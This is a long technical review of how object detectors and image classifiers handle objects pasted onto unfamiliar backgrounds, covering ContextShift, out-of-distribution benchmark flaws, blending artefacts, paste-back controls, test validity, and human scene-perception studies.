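| −0.11 to −0.05 | −3.6% | +0.8% |
| −0.05 to 0.04 | −5.9% | +0.7% |
| 0.04 to 0.74 | −9.9% | −0.6% |

In the least compatible scenes, more than a fifth of the objects that would otherwise have had a candidate had none, while the remaining candidates were almost as confident as before. Lowering the threshold even to 0.01 recovered only part of the lost recall. Zlotnikov and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar backgrounds hurt detection mainly by preventing detectors from forming candidates.

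This conclusion is good enough for a farm, since nobody would run a detector at a threshold below 0.01, but it goes too far as an explanation of what happens inside the detector. If a box's confidence drops from 0.60 to 0.008, the test records the box as missing, even though the detector still outputs it. The last column also excludes such cases, because it covers only objects with a candidate both before and after the edit, so it leaves out the largest losses of confidence.

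This matters most for Deformable DETR, RF-DETR-L and D-FINE-L. These detectors produce a fixed number of boxes for every image and give most of them very low confidence. A tester would have to remove the confidence floor of 0.01 and look at all the boxes to find out whether the detectors place no box on the cow or place one with a confidence below the floor.

On plain backgrounds, the share of objects with a candidate box and the confidence of the remaining candidates fell by similar amounts. The falls were 8.4% and 6.3% on noise, and 2.8% and 3.0% on solid colours. Rotation also lowered both about equally (1.6% and 1.4%). Missing boxes are therefore the main problem on natural backgrounds and when objects shrink, but not after every edit.

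### Why familiar scenes also cause misses

Detectors did best when the object and the scene were nearly unrelated, and worse when the scene was either very likely or very unlikely for the object. If detectors use the scene as a cue, they should do worse in unlikely scenes, but they should also do best in the most compatible ones. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn narrow patterns from familiar scenes, such as the usual size and position of a cow in a pasture, and that a pasted cow doesn't fit them.

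The choice of backgrounds could produce the same result. The researchers rejected backgrounds with detectable objects, but a typical dining room contains chairs and a table. The dining rooms they kept must therefore be unusual, so a high NPMI may overstate how well these photographs suit a chair. The groups may also contain different mixes of objects, because only some classes have any scene with an NPMI near 0.7. A class that is hard to detect could then lower the score for the most compatible scenes.

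### Checks with other blending and with real photographs

To check whether the pasting caused the misses, Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the main test with five blending methods, from a raw cut-out with a hard edge to heavy smoothing and brightness correction. They tested each method on 32,370 pairs of object and background. The size of the losses varied with the method, but detectors always missed more objects in less compatible scenes, so a single flaw, such as a hard edge, is unlikely to explain the pattern. However, they did not test pasting the object back into its own scene, the control discussed in the next section.

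They also looked for the pattern in unedited COCO photographs. They used a classifier trained on Places365 to label the scene in each photograph, then sorted the resulting 36,335 object-scene pairs into five equal groups by NPMI. The middle group again had the best results. Compared with that group, the least compatible group had 23–35% lower AP and 29–66% more misses, and the most compatible group had 6–14% lower AP and 8–23% more misses.

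Pasting can't explain these differences, but the groups contain different objects, and the comparison doesn't control for size or crowding. A car in a photograph of a bedroom is probably small and seen through a window. Books go very well with libraries, where a single photograph may show dozens of thin, overlapping spines. Small and crowded objects are hard to detect in any scene, so they could lower the results at both ends of the scale even if detectors ignored the background. A fairer check would compare objects of the same class and similar size, with similar numbers of neighbours.

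Detectors miss more objects in unlikely scenes in both the composites and the real photographs, so it is reasonable to believe that an unlikely background causes some of these misses. The dip in highly compatible scenes is smaller in the real photographs and has more alternative explanations.

### Training on edited images

If detectors miss objects because they have learned to associate them with certain scenes, training on edited images should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs, once with the photographs alone and once with each of eight added sets of about 11,000 edited images. On 990 unedited test photographs, the detectors trained with edited images missed 9–22% fewer objects than the one trained without them.

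They also report a 1–3% rise in AP, but this is probably the drop in misses expressed another way. In every row of their table, AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1, so "AP" there appears to be the share of objects found.

Training helped much less on changed backgrounds. The detector trained without edited images kept 35% of its AP when the background changed, and the one trained on changed backgrounds kept 39%. Both are far below the 93% that YOLO26M kept in the main test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

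The paper also claims that training on changed backgrounds helped with the other edits, raising the average score by 11.3 percentage points. But the average for the detector trained on changed backgrounds leaves out the background test, which is by far the hardest, while the comparison detector's average includes it. On the four tests that both averages include (shrinking, enlarging, rotating and moving), the detector trained on changed backgrounds averages 88.0 and the comparison detector 87.2, a gain of less than one point.

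### False alarms on images without known objects

*ContextShift* can't be used to measure how often an unfamiliar scene makes a detector report something that isn't there, because its backgrounds contain nothing detectable. Other researchers study this with images that contain no objects from the detector's classes. Any detection in such an image should be a false alarm, so the images don't need box annotations. But if an image does contain one of these objects, such as an extra cow that a generator added to the background, a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm.

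Xuefeng Du and colleagues introduced the usual benchmark in 2022, along with a method called VOS. It uses detectors trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with 20 object classes, or on the street scenes of BDD100K. The out-of-distribution test images come from COCO and OpenImages and supposedly contain no objects from the training classes. The benchmark tests filters that score how familiar each detection looks, so that a user can discard the unfamiliar ones. It treats every detection on the detector's ordinary test images as right and every detection on the out-of-distribution images as wrong.

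The main measure is AUROC, the probability that the filter rates a randomly chosen "right" detection as more familiar than a randomly chosen "wrong" one. A filter that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one has 100%.

In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the test images and found known objects in many of them. For PASCAL VOC, 142 images contained a dining table and 106 contained a person or part of a person. Many of the tables had no label, because the annotators had labelled only the food and cutlery on them. The evaluation therefore counted an error against any detector that correctly found such a table, and against any filter that kept the detection.

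*SAM3-O2D2* (2026) describes a filter that checks each detection with SAM3, a separate model that finds objects by name. In one image that supposedly had no known objects, the detector found a bottle and SAM3 confirmed it, but the benchmark counted this as a mistake by the filter.

Assuming that every detection on an ordinary test image is correct also causes errors. The filter in *SAM3-O2D2* rejected 5% of these detections. In nearly all of them (4.73 of the 5 percentage points), the detector had made a mistake, such as giving the wrong class or drawing a box where there was no object. The remaining 0.27 percentage points were correct detections of real objects.

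Montoya and colleagues also point out that the benchmark excludes images in which the detector finds nothing. The detector trained on BDD100K found nothing in 59% of the OpenImages test set, so the published scores are based on the other 41%. Reporting nothing is right for a detector that counts cows on a farm, but a car's detector should not ignore a camel in the road.

Their corrected benchmark has 7,767 images in six sets. They automatically removed images with labelled objects of known classes, then inspected the rest by hand. For PASCAL VOC, they also added new images and divided the images into "near" ones, which show objects similar to a known class, such as a zebra (similar to a horse) or a fox (similar to a dog), and "far" ones, which do not. They call the images for BDD100K "farther" because everyday objects have little in common with street scenes.

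The corrected benchmark also uses boxes around the unknown objects. Suppose the images contain 100 camels, and the detector and filter together mark 14 as unknown objects, label 10 as cows and miss the other 76. Recall of unknown objects is then 14%. The normalised open-set error, the paper's term for the share mistaken for a known class, is 10%.

With this measure, Montoya and colleagues found that detectors mistook near objects for known ones most often and farther objects least often. Detectors and filters together correctly marked about 14% of the near objects as unknown. For farther objects, the figure was about 3% with filters based on the detector's final output and about 9% with filters based on its internal features. The detectors ignored most unknown objects. AUROC showed no clear difference between near and far objects, so it would not have revealed any of this.

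Removing the known objects seems to have barely changed the older scores. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) reports an AUROC of 89.6 for VOS on the original COCO images. On the corrected COCO images, VOS scored 90.0 for near objects and 89.1 for far ones. The comparison isn't exact because the corrected sets also contain new images, but it suggests that the stray tables and people are a smaller problem than what the benchmark fails to measure.

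Even in a perfectly cleaned test set, the known and unknown objects come from different collections, so a filter could score well by recognizing the style of the photographs. To check for this, Lee and colleagues placed a box the same size as each detection elsewhere in the same image, where the detector had found nothing, and compared their filter's scores for these boxes between collections. If the scores depend only on the objects, the AUROC for these boxes should be 50. It was within 6 points of 50 for three of the four pairs of collections, but 73.5 for PASCAL VOC against OpenImages.

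Lee and colleagues conclude that their filter partly separates these collections using boxes that contain no objects. However, their method ensures only that the detector found nothing in those boxes. Detectors miss most unknown objects, so some of the OpenImages boxes may contain one, which would also raise the AUROC. Either way, the difference between the collections may account for part of the filter's score of 94.5 for this pair. Lee and colleagues still use the original test images, although they cite the work that found known objects in them.

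The size of a box can also distort these scores. With a single threshold for all boxes, one version of the filter wrongly rejected between 0.05% and 20% of known objects, depending on the size of the box and whether it touched the edge of the image. Comparing each box only with others of similar size raised the filter's average AUROC on PASCAL VOC from 74.2 to 91.8, with no change to the detector.

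### Training detectors to ignore unknown objects

Filters remove false alarms after detection, but a detector can also be trained to produce fewer of them. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) generated images of unknown objects that resemble the known classes and trained YOLO detectors to give those objects a low objectness score, the estimated likelihood that a region contains any object of interest. Together with a filter, this reduced false alarms on unknown objects by 88% for detectors trained on BDD100K.

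*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) combines this approach with a study of flaws in the benchmarks. In the 2026 journal version, Wu and colleagues report a 91% reduction for a YOLO detector on BDD100K and extend the method to Faster R-CNN and to RT-DETR, another fast detector.

False alarms are easy to reduce if recall is allowed to fall, since a detector that reports nothing raises no false alarms. Training a detector to ignore unfamiliar objects might also make it miss familiar objects in unfamiliar scenes, the error that became more common in *ContextShift*. A farm that wants fewer camels reported as cows should therefore also check how many cows the retrained detector finds on concrete, on snow and at dusk.

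## Whether a composite tests the background or the pasting

Suppose a tester cuts a cow out of a pasture photograph, pastes it onto a photograph of a beach, and the detector misses it. The sand may be the reason, but the tester has changed several other things too:

- The cut leaves an abrupt edge around the cow, and a rough outline may slice off an ear or the tail.
- An outline that is slightly too wide takes some of the pasture with it, so the cow on the beach has a green fringe.
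- The light on the cow still comes from the pasture. The cow may be bright on its left side while everything else on the beach is bright on the right.
- The cow casts no shadow on the sand. Grass may have hidden its hooves in the original, so it now seems to float.
- The cow may be too large for its distance, or the camera may have looked down on the cow but straight along the beach.
- The cow may be sharper, grainier or more heavily compressed than the sand around it, especially after resizing.

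The clearest evidence that such flaws matter comes from studies of how pasted edges affect training. In *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017), detectors trained on composites with hard edges performed poorly. Training on several copies of each scene, with the same objects in the same places and only the blending varied, raised AP by 8 points compared with no blending. *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Unblended pasting gave the worst results, three kinds of blur did about equally well, and a mixture of all four methods worked best.

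If every object in the training images has a hard edge from pasting, a detector can learn to find objects by that edge, which doesn't help it with real photographs. A detector trained on photographs has no reason to learn this. A hard edge in a test image might make an object harder for it to detect, or easier by making the object stand out, so results from training on composites don't show how much pasting affects a test.

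Other mismatches don't always do serious harm in training. In *Semantically-Guided Domain Randomization for Industrial Object Detection in Low-Image-Budget Regimes*, Araya-Martinez, Mohan and Lambrecht (2026) trained a detector for car parts on 200 images, half of them composites with generated backgrounds. They warn that the pasted parts may not match the scene in light, shadows, colour and scale. The detector still reached an mAP of 73.9 on real photographs, compared with 69.7 for one trained only on ordinary computer renderings, though they trained each detector only once.

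### What blending repairs and what it adds

Testers can reduce many of these flaws, but every method also alters the image in some new way.

| Method | How it works | What it repairs | What it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathering | fades the object into the background over a few pixels | the hard edge | a halo, or a wider fringe of the old scene |
| Colour matching | shifts the object's average colour and brightness towards those of the new scene | a difference in overall tone | an unnaturally pale or dark object |
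| Seamless cloning | keeps the contrasts within the object but fits its edge to the new background | the edge and the tone | colours from the new scene throughout the object |
| Harmonisation | a trained network adjusts the object's colours, and in some versions its lighting | tone, and sometimes the direction of the light | changes to the object that differ from scene to scene |
| Generative editing | an image generator redraws the object as part of the scene | light, shadows, reflections and contact with the ground | a new pose or altered markings |

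Seamless cloning, also called Poisson blending, preserves the differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels of the object. Suppose a row of pixels crosses a dark cow on grass, where, on a scale from 0 to 255, the grass has a brightness of 100 and the cow's three pixels have 40, 50 and 40. Blending the cow into snow with a brightness of 200 changes its pixels to 140, 150 and 140. The differences between neighbours are unchanged and the edge no longer looks cut out, but the dark cow is now pale grey.

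Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Bridge from Paste to Place*, use this side effect deliberately to train a program that corrects the colours of pasted objects. They made some of the wrongly coloured training examples by cloning each object into an unrelated background. *DeePaste* (2021) reports that seamless cloning often hides large parts of the object, which is a worse problem.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also show one harmonisation program relighting an object convincingly but giving it no shadow, and one generative program changing the object's pose. Generators can also erase fine detail such as small text. The team's own program, Paste2Place, starts from the pasted image and predicts how to correct the light on the object and the shadows and reflections it adds to the scene. They trained it on 86,273 pairs of images, each with a crude paste and a correct version, most of them from 3D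 rendering software. The program keeps the position and size that the user chose, so it doesn't correct a cow that is too large for its distance.

The main advantage of composites is that the cow stays the same while the background changes, and heavy editing partly undermines this. A harmonisation program will alter the same cow differently on snow and on sand, so a difference in recall between the two may come from the alterations. But real snow also changes the light on a cow. Testers should therefore edit the object as little as possible to isolate the background, but they need the more realistic image, despite the less controlled comparison, if they want to know how the detector would handle a cow standing on snow.

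Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated their test for *ContextShift* with several blending methods. This can rule out a flaw that only some of the methods have, but not one they all share, such as a missing shadow.

### Pasting the object back

A paste-back control directly measures the effect of pasting. The tester cuts out each object, pastes it back in the same place on its original background, and runs the detector again.

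Suppose a test has 100 cows. The detector finds 92 of them in the original photographs, 89 when the tester cuts them out and pastes them back in place, and 71 when the tester pastes them onto new backgrounds. If the tester skipped the pasted-back control, the new backgrounds would appear to account for the whole 21-point drop in recall. With the control, the tester can attribute 3 percentage points to pasting and 18 to everything else that changed.

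The control has to put the cow through every step the composites go through, including resizing, feathering and compression. If the tester makes a plain cut with no resizing and pastes the cow back in exactly the same place, every pixel matches the original. Recall can't change, so pasting would seem harmless even if the same cut leaves an obvious outline on sand.

Even with a careful control, the 18 points may include damage from pasting, because several flaws appear only on a new background. A cow pasted back into its own pasture has the right light, size, camera angle and sharpness. Its shadow is still on the ground, and a green fringe around the cow is invisible against the grass. On the beach, all of these can be wrong. The 3 points mostly measure flaws that don't depend on a mismatch with the scene, so they probably understate the harm pasting does on the beach.

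A second control, pasting each cow into a different pasture, can separate some of this harm from the effect of sand. The light and camera angle may not match, but the kind of background is the same. If the detector finds 82 cows, moving a cow to another photograph of a pasture lowers the score by 7 points, and replacing grass with sand lowers it by another 11. ImageNet-9, an earlier set of composites for testing classifiers, allows a similar comparison because it includes backgrounds from images of the same class and from images of random classes.

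This control is also imperfect. Two pastures under grey skies have more similar light than a pasture and a sunny beach, so some of the 11 points may still come from a larger mismatch in lighting. Choosing pastures and beaches with similar weather, sun and camera height would reduce the problem.

### A test of 40 classifiers

*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Karl Li, 2026) reports a large test of composites that used a grey background and a paste-back control. It tests classifiers, so its numbers don't apply to detectors, but a detector test could use the same design.

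Li cut 100 each of cars, buses, dogs, trucks, cats, airplanes, horses and trains out of COCO photographs. He pasted every object at the same size onto eight kinds of background: sky, trees, concrete walls, grass, snow, sea, buildings and clouds. A pairing gives each kind of object its own kind of background, for example trucks on the sea and airplanes on buildings.

He divided 40 classifiers into two halves of similar accuracy and used one half to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds. For each combination of object and background, he compared their accuracy with their accuracy on the same object against flat grey, then chose the pairing with the largest total drop in accuracy. He tested the other half on this pairing and on 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Because both sides consist of composites, any drop in accuracy that pasting causes equally on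 every background cancels out.

Li also pasted all 800 objects back into their own photographs. He excluded any held-out classifier whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8.

| | Photographs used to choose the pairing | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out classifiers that passed the paste-back check | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Accuracy on random pairings | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| Accuracy on the hardest pairing | 42.4% | 43.7% |
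| Drop, in percentage points | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Lower bound of the drop, ignoring the search | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Lower bound of the drop, allowing for the search | 1.3 | not needed |

The new photographs were necessary because the hardest of 40,320 possible pairings will usually look harder than it really is. Suppose a classifier is right half the time on every background. With 100 composites for each combination of object and background, chance typically moves its measured accuracy on each combination by about 5 points. The pairing that looks hardest will tend to contain combinations where accuracy fell by chance.

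Testing other classifiers on the same composites doesn't remove this problem. If a patch of wall happens to camouflage the airplane pasted onto it, many classifiers will miss it. After Li corrected for the search, the lower bound on the original photographs fell to 1.3 points, below the 3 points he had set in advance as the smallest drop worth counting. The search never used the new photographs, so their lower bound of 4.2 points needs no correction. A third set of photographs gave a drop of 7.1 points.

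Li also tried a more flexible search, which matched individual objects with individual background photographs, rather than kinds of object with kinds of background, to make accuracy as low as possible. The resulting arrangement lowered accuracy by 11.8 points on the photographs used to choose it, but by only 2.8 points when he filled it with new photographs, which shows how misleading the results of such a search can be.

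### What pasting did to the classifiers

Six of the 20 held-out classifiers failed the paste-back check on the new photographs, and four of those six had gained correct answers. Pasting can therefore make objects easier to recognize as well as harder. Excluding the six hardly changed the main result. The 14 classifiers that passed lost 6.6 points on the hardest pairing, compared with 6.9 for all 20 together.

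Pasting can change a model's answers even when the model passes the check. One classifier that passed got 11 objects wrong that it had named correctly in the originals, but it also corrected 16 of its earlier mistakes, for a net gain of 5. The total in a detector test can hide changes in the same way. A drop from 92 cows to 89 could mean the detector lost three cows, or lost ten and found seven others, so testers should count losses and gains separately.

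To check whether the cut edges caused the drop on the hardest pairing, Li shaved a pixel off the edge of every object and, in a separate test, blurred the edges. The drop changed by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. The exact shape of the edge therefore explains little of the drop, but neither edit corrects an object's lighting or sharpness.

Such mismatches could matter most for airplanes, which lost 22.9 points on buildings in the new photographs. Trucks on the sea lost 13.9 points, and these two combinations account for about 70% of the total drop. In the first set of photographs, the classifiers used to choose the pairing were 51 points less accurate on airplanes against buildings than against grey, but only 5 points less accurate against sky. Part of this difference between buildings and sky may come from pasting, because many of the airplanes were probably cut from photographs of the sky. An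 airplane cut from one sky has roughly the right light for another, and a blue fringe doesn't show there.

Li's scoring may also exaggerate the losses for airplanes. For each label, he added up the probabilities that a classifier gave to all the ImageNet classes under it, and there are 118 classes of dog but only one of airplane. A classifier that gave each of the 1,000 classes the same probability would give dogs 11.8% and airplanes 0.1%, and would answer "dog". That could also help explain why accuracy on dogs barely changed on any background. But trains have only one class too, and their accuracy hardly changed either, so the scoring can't be the whole explanation.

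Unfamiliar combinations don't fully explain the results either. The sea appears in only 2% of COCO's training photographs of trucks, but buildings appear in 37% of its training photographs of airplanes. Buildings may instead clutter the background and make any outline harder to see.

### Test images that are no longer valid

Software testing researchers met a related problem before these studies of backgrounds. Around 2017 to 2020, they wrote programs that altered images until a classifier made a mistake. They counted each mistake as a fault in the classifier, but some of the altered images no longer showed anything the classifier should have recognized.

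Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three of these programs on classifiers for handwritten digits and house numbers. They trained another network to score how typical an image was of the classifier's training data, and counted images that scored below a threshold as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated images were invalid, and one program produced no valid images.

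The invalid images also made the tests look more thorough. Testers often measured thoroughness by neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that respond strongly to at least one test image. Across this and three similar measures, invalid images scored at least as high as valid ones in 72% of comparisons.

This definition of validity is poorly suited to tests of new backgrounds because it rejects images that look unlike the training data. It could reject a clear picture of a cow on a beach just because the detector's training images contain no cows on beaches, even though that absence may be the reason for the test.

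*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) uses a definition of validity that suits composites better. An image is valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. The paper distinguishes validity from realism, since an edited dog can look very strange and still be recognizable. By this definition, a cow on the moon is a valid test image.

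They compared five image generators, using two automatic validators and 220 people. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and matched people's judgments 78% of the time. Some of the disagreements came from changed backgrounds. Dola and colleagues' validator accepted only 37% of one generator's handwritten digits, largely because the backgrounds were no longer completely black, but people recognized all of them. Both validators also made the opposite error, accepting all 20 pizza images from another generator, while people rejected four of the ten images they agreed on among themselves.

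An image can also be valid but have the wrong label. Every generated house number began as a picture of a 5, and people recognized most of the results as digits. But on average they read only 38% of the valid ones as a 5, and for two programs only 9%. If people and the classifier both read a picture as a 1, the test counts the classifier's correct answer as a mistake.

Simple pasting is less likely to turn one kind of object into another, but it can make an object unrecognizable. People may identify a distant white sheep partly by the field around it, and the same few pixels on snow could look like a rock. A tester can show people the originals, the pasted-back versions and the composites, then calculate the detector's recall using only the animals that people recognize in all three. This avoids penalizing the detector for missing animals that nobody could identify.

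How testers question people affects the result. For the pizza images, Riccio and Tonella let people choose between the expected label, the classifier's answer, another real object and no real object. Seeing "pizza" in a list may help someone recognize a pizza they would otherwise miss. The researchers also discarded images on which two people disagreed, which removed about a quarter to a third of the house-number images, probably including many of the hardest. A detector test also needs people to mark where the object is, because blending can hide part of an animal and leave the original box too large.

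Pasting may have caused a detector's mistake even when everyone recognizes the object. People easily ignore a green fringe or a missing shadow, but a detector might not. Human recognition can therefore confirm the label, but it can't replace a paste-back control.

A rule that keeps only recognizable images can also be too strict for images from the place where the detector will be used. A distant cow at dusk may be a few grey pixels that nobody can identify in a single frame, even though the rest of the video clearly shows a cow walking there. The rule would leave that cow out of the test, but a farm that counts its herd needs to know whether the detector finds it.

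## Whether relying on the background is a fault

Someone who sees a few grey pixels in a photo of a pasture at dusk may reasonably take them for a cow, but would be less likely to if the photo showed a motorway. Yet when a detector finds cows on grass and misses them on sand, researchers often say it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training images but has nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow.

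People who consider this a fault argue that a cow's surroundings don't change what it is, so a detector that needs grass to recognize a cow will fail when the cow walks into a concrete yard. The associations it has learned may not hold even on an ordinary farm. COCO consists of pictures that people chose to take, and they probably photograph cows in summer pastures more often than in the sheds where many dairy herds spend the winter.

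The opposing view is that context is evidence, and a detector that ignores it will make more mistakes. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) describes how surroundings help people identify a partly hidden object and let a program concentrate on the places where an object is likely to be. Context matters most when the object is hard to see. *Empirical Upper Bound, Error Diagnosis and Invariance Analysis of Modern Object Detectors* (2020) reproduces an example from the vision researcher Antonio Torralba, in which the same blurred shape looks like a car in one picture and, rotated 90 degrees, like a pedestrian in another.

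### The argument in odds

The prior odds of a cow are the odds before anyone looks at the object itself, and they depend on how often cows appear in that kind of scene. The appearance evidence is how many times more often an object looks like this when it is a cow than when it is something else. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

$$\text{odds of a cow} = \text{appearance evidence} \times \text{prior odds}$$

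Suppose a dim brown shape appears in 40% of frames with a cow and in 2% of frames without one. The appearance evidence for a cow is then 20 to 1, whereas a clear view of a whole cow might give 10,000 to 1.

| | Usual scene, prior odds 1 to 10 | Unusual scene, prior odds 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dim shape, 20 to 1 | 2 to 1, a probability of 0.67 | 1 to 50, a probability of 0.02 |
| Clear view, 10,000 to 1 | 1,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999 | 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91 |

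A detector is right to report a dim shape in a scene where the object is common and to ignore the same shape where the object is rare. But the background should make little difference when the view is clear. A detector that misses a large, well-lit cow because the cow is standing on sand gives the background more weight than the odds of finding a cow there justify. Those who consider reliance on the background a fault and those who don't should therefore agree about clear views. They disagree mostly about objects that are small, blurred or partly hidden.

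### A test with no empty scenes

Suppose the unusual scene is a road, and a year of footage contains 100 frames with a cow on the road and 100,000 without. The dim shape appears in 40 of the frames with a cow and 2,000 of those without. Compared with a detector that reports every such shape, one that ignores them all misses the cow in 40 frames but raises 2,000 fewer false alarms.

Now suppose a tester pastes a cow into each of 100 road scenes and includes no empty scenes. The first detector finds 40 cows with no false alarms, and the second finds none. The first looks much better because the test leaves out the empty scenes, where it would have raised false alarms. Cows are rare on the roads where the detectors will be used, but every test scene has one, so the second detector scores worse for relying on a prior that is correct in deployment.

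A detector deserves the penalty if the prior will change. One trained mostly on pastures may put the odds against a cow on concrete at 1,000 to 1, but on a farm where cows cross a concrete yard every day, the prior odds of a cow might be 1 to 5. The same dim shape then has odds of 4 to 1 of being a cow, or a probability of 0.8, and ignoring it is a mistake. In Brunswik's terms, the background has lost its validity as a cue in the new environment.

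Relying on the background is also a fault if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Reporting a possible cow makes sense when the odds that it is a cow are greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. At odds of 1 to 50, the farm should want an alert if missing a cow on the road is more than 50 times as bad as checking an empty frame, which seems likely if the miss could cause a crash.

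Lowering the confidence threshold may be enough to get those alerts without retraining, but Zlotnikov and colleagues found that it recovered only some of the objects missed on new backgrounds.

### What people do

People rely on context too, although psychologists disagree about whether it changes what they see or only what they guess. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, named an object, showed a drawing of a scene for 150 milliseconds, and asked whether the object at a marked position was the one named. In some scenes, that object violated one to three of five usual relations with its surroundings. A fire hydrant, for example, might float in the air, let the building behind it show through, stand in a kitchen, sit on top of a mailbox, or be larger than a building.

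Viewers were slower and less accurate when an object broke any of these relations except the one about showing through. Breaking more relations generally made the object harder to detect. A hydrant on a mailbox in a street was as hard to detect as one in a kitchen, so detection depended on more than the kind of scene. Other objects in the same scene were no harder to detect than usual.

The psychologists Hollingworth and Henderson objected that viewers may simply have said "yes" more readily when the named object suited the scene. Davenport (2005) explains in *Context in Object and Scene Perception* that when the object was absent, viewers wrongly reported it more often in a scene where it belonged, but the analysis averaged these false alarms over all scenes.

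Suppose viewers are asked whether a scene contains a sofa. In living rooms, they say "yes" 80% of the time when a sofa is present and 30% of the time when it is absent. In streets, the figures are 60% and 10%. The gap between correct and false reports is 50 points in both places. If an analyst uses the average false-alarm rate of 20% for both, the gap becomes 60 points in living rooms and 40 in streets, and context seems to have helped viewers see the sofas. When Hollingworth and Henderson used a separate false-alarm rate for each type of scene, the advantage disappeared.

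A farm needs to count its detector's false alarms separately for each kind of scene. Otherwise it can't tell whether the detector is better at finding cows in pastures or just more likely to report them there. It doesn't need to know whether the detector recognizes the cow itself or infers it from the background.

Davenport and Mary Potter tried to avoid the problem in experiments published in 2004. They pasted objects into 28 colour photographs of fitting or unfitting scenes, showed each picture for 80 milliseconds followed by a mask, and asked viewers to type what they had seen. Because nobody suggested an answer and no picture appeared twice, viewers had less reason to favour particular answers. They still named objects more accurately in fitting scenes, and named the scene more accurately when it contained a fitting object. Davenport (2007) later found that two objects from the same setting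 were easier to name than two from different settings, whether or not they suited the background.

However, viewers in the 2004 experiments did best when the object had no background. A fitting scene is therefore better than an unfitting one, but it may still make an object harder to pick out than having no background. *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* reports the opposite effect in two online experiments with 300 people in total. Participants were worse at noticing changes to objects that suited the scene and at telling such objects apart. Context may help people name an object while making them less attentive to its details, but the 2004 and online experiments differ in too many ways to establish that.

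### Context and the size of the object

*When Pigs Fly* (Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared people with neural networks on the same images. One experiment used a 3D simulator to make 15,773 pictures of household objects, some floating, enlarged or in unlikely rooms. About 400 people saw a box marking the object's position, then the picture for 200 milliseconds, and typed one word to name the object. People recognized objects better in a normal scene than on plain grey, especially when the objects were small. A small object floating in an unlikely room was much harder to recognize than one on grey.

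The team also tested networks on an earlier set of composites for which human results were available. The table gives the percentage recognized among the smallest and the largest objects in the set. The smallest were about as wide as a fingertip at arm's length.

| | Original scene | Pasted into a fitting scene | Pasted into an unfitting scene | Almost no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Smallest objects** | | | | |
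| People | 56.0 | 18.8 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| CRTNet | 50.2 | 43.9 | 10.6 | 17.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 24.9 | 10.9 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| DenseNet, object only | 13.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 12.5 |
| **Largest objects** | | | | |
| People | 88.7 | 70.7 | 59.0 | 77.4 |
| CRTNet | 92.9 | 87.7 | 66.4 | 83.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.5 | 64.3 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| DenseNet, object only | 74.9 | 67.2 | 63.5 | 74.9 |

Compared with almost no context, the original scene raised people's accuracy by 46 percentage points for the smallest objects, 28 and 17 for the two middle sizes, and 11 for the largest. As the odds argument predicts, context helped more when the evidence from appearance was weaker. But pasting the smallest objects into a scene of the right kind removed most of the benefit, lowering people's accuracy from 56.0% to 18.8%. Bomatter and colleagues suggest this may be due to unnatural edges, wrong relative sizes or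 the loss of cues specific to the original photograph. Composite images can therefore understate how much ordinary context helps.

CRTNet is the team's own network. It makes one prediction from the object and its surroundings, $y_{t,c}$, and another from the object alone, $y_t$, then combines them:

$$y = p\,y_t + (1 - p)\,y_{t,c}$$

The weight $p$ is the network's confidence in the prediction from the object alone. If that prediction gives "cow" a probability of 0.9, the other prediction gives it 0.2, and $p$ is 0.8, the final probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.76. The surroundings affect the result more when the object is hard to recognize.

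DenseNet, the type of network CRTNet uses to process its images, received only the part of each image inside the box. CRTNet scored 18 to 37 points higher than DenseNet in the original scenes, and the two were within five points of each other at every object size in the unfitting scenes. When the smallest objects were moved from their original scenes to unfitting ones, CRTNet's score fell 40 points and DenseNet's only 2. A tester who compared only the drops would call DenseNet far more robust, even though CRTNet's large drop comes almost entirely from how well it does when the context is right.

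All the networks were given the object's position, so these results cover recognizing objects but not finding them. The comparison with people is also inexact, because people could type any word while each network chose from a fixed list. In the household pictures, CRTNet's accuracy correlated with people's at 0.89 across 12 conditions. A version of CRTNet that used only the object had the same correlation, so this isn't evidence that CRTNet and people use context in the same way.

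### Recognizing an object from the background alone

Classifiers can use context without being designed to. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and made the composites known as ImageNet-9. Classifiers trained on backgrounds with the object removed correctly classified about 40–50% of ordinary photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class instead.

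They also estimated that a standard classifier needed the background for 35% of images, meaning that it was right on the full photograph but wrong when the object was on a random background. Some of those errors come from pasting. In the table below, the classifier trained on ordinary photographs loses 32 points when objects move to random backgrounds, but it loses 12 even when the new backgrounds come from the objects' own class.

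| Training images | Ordinary photographs | Background from the same class | Random background | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 40.5 |
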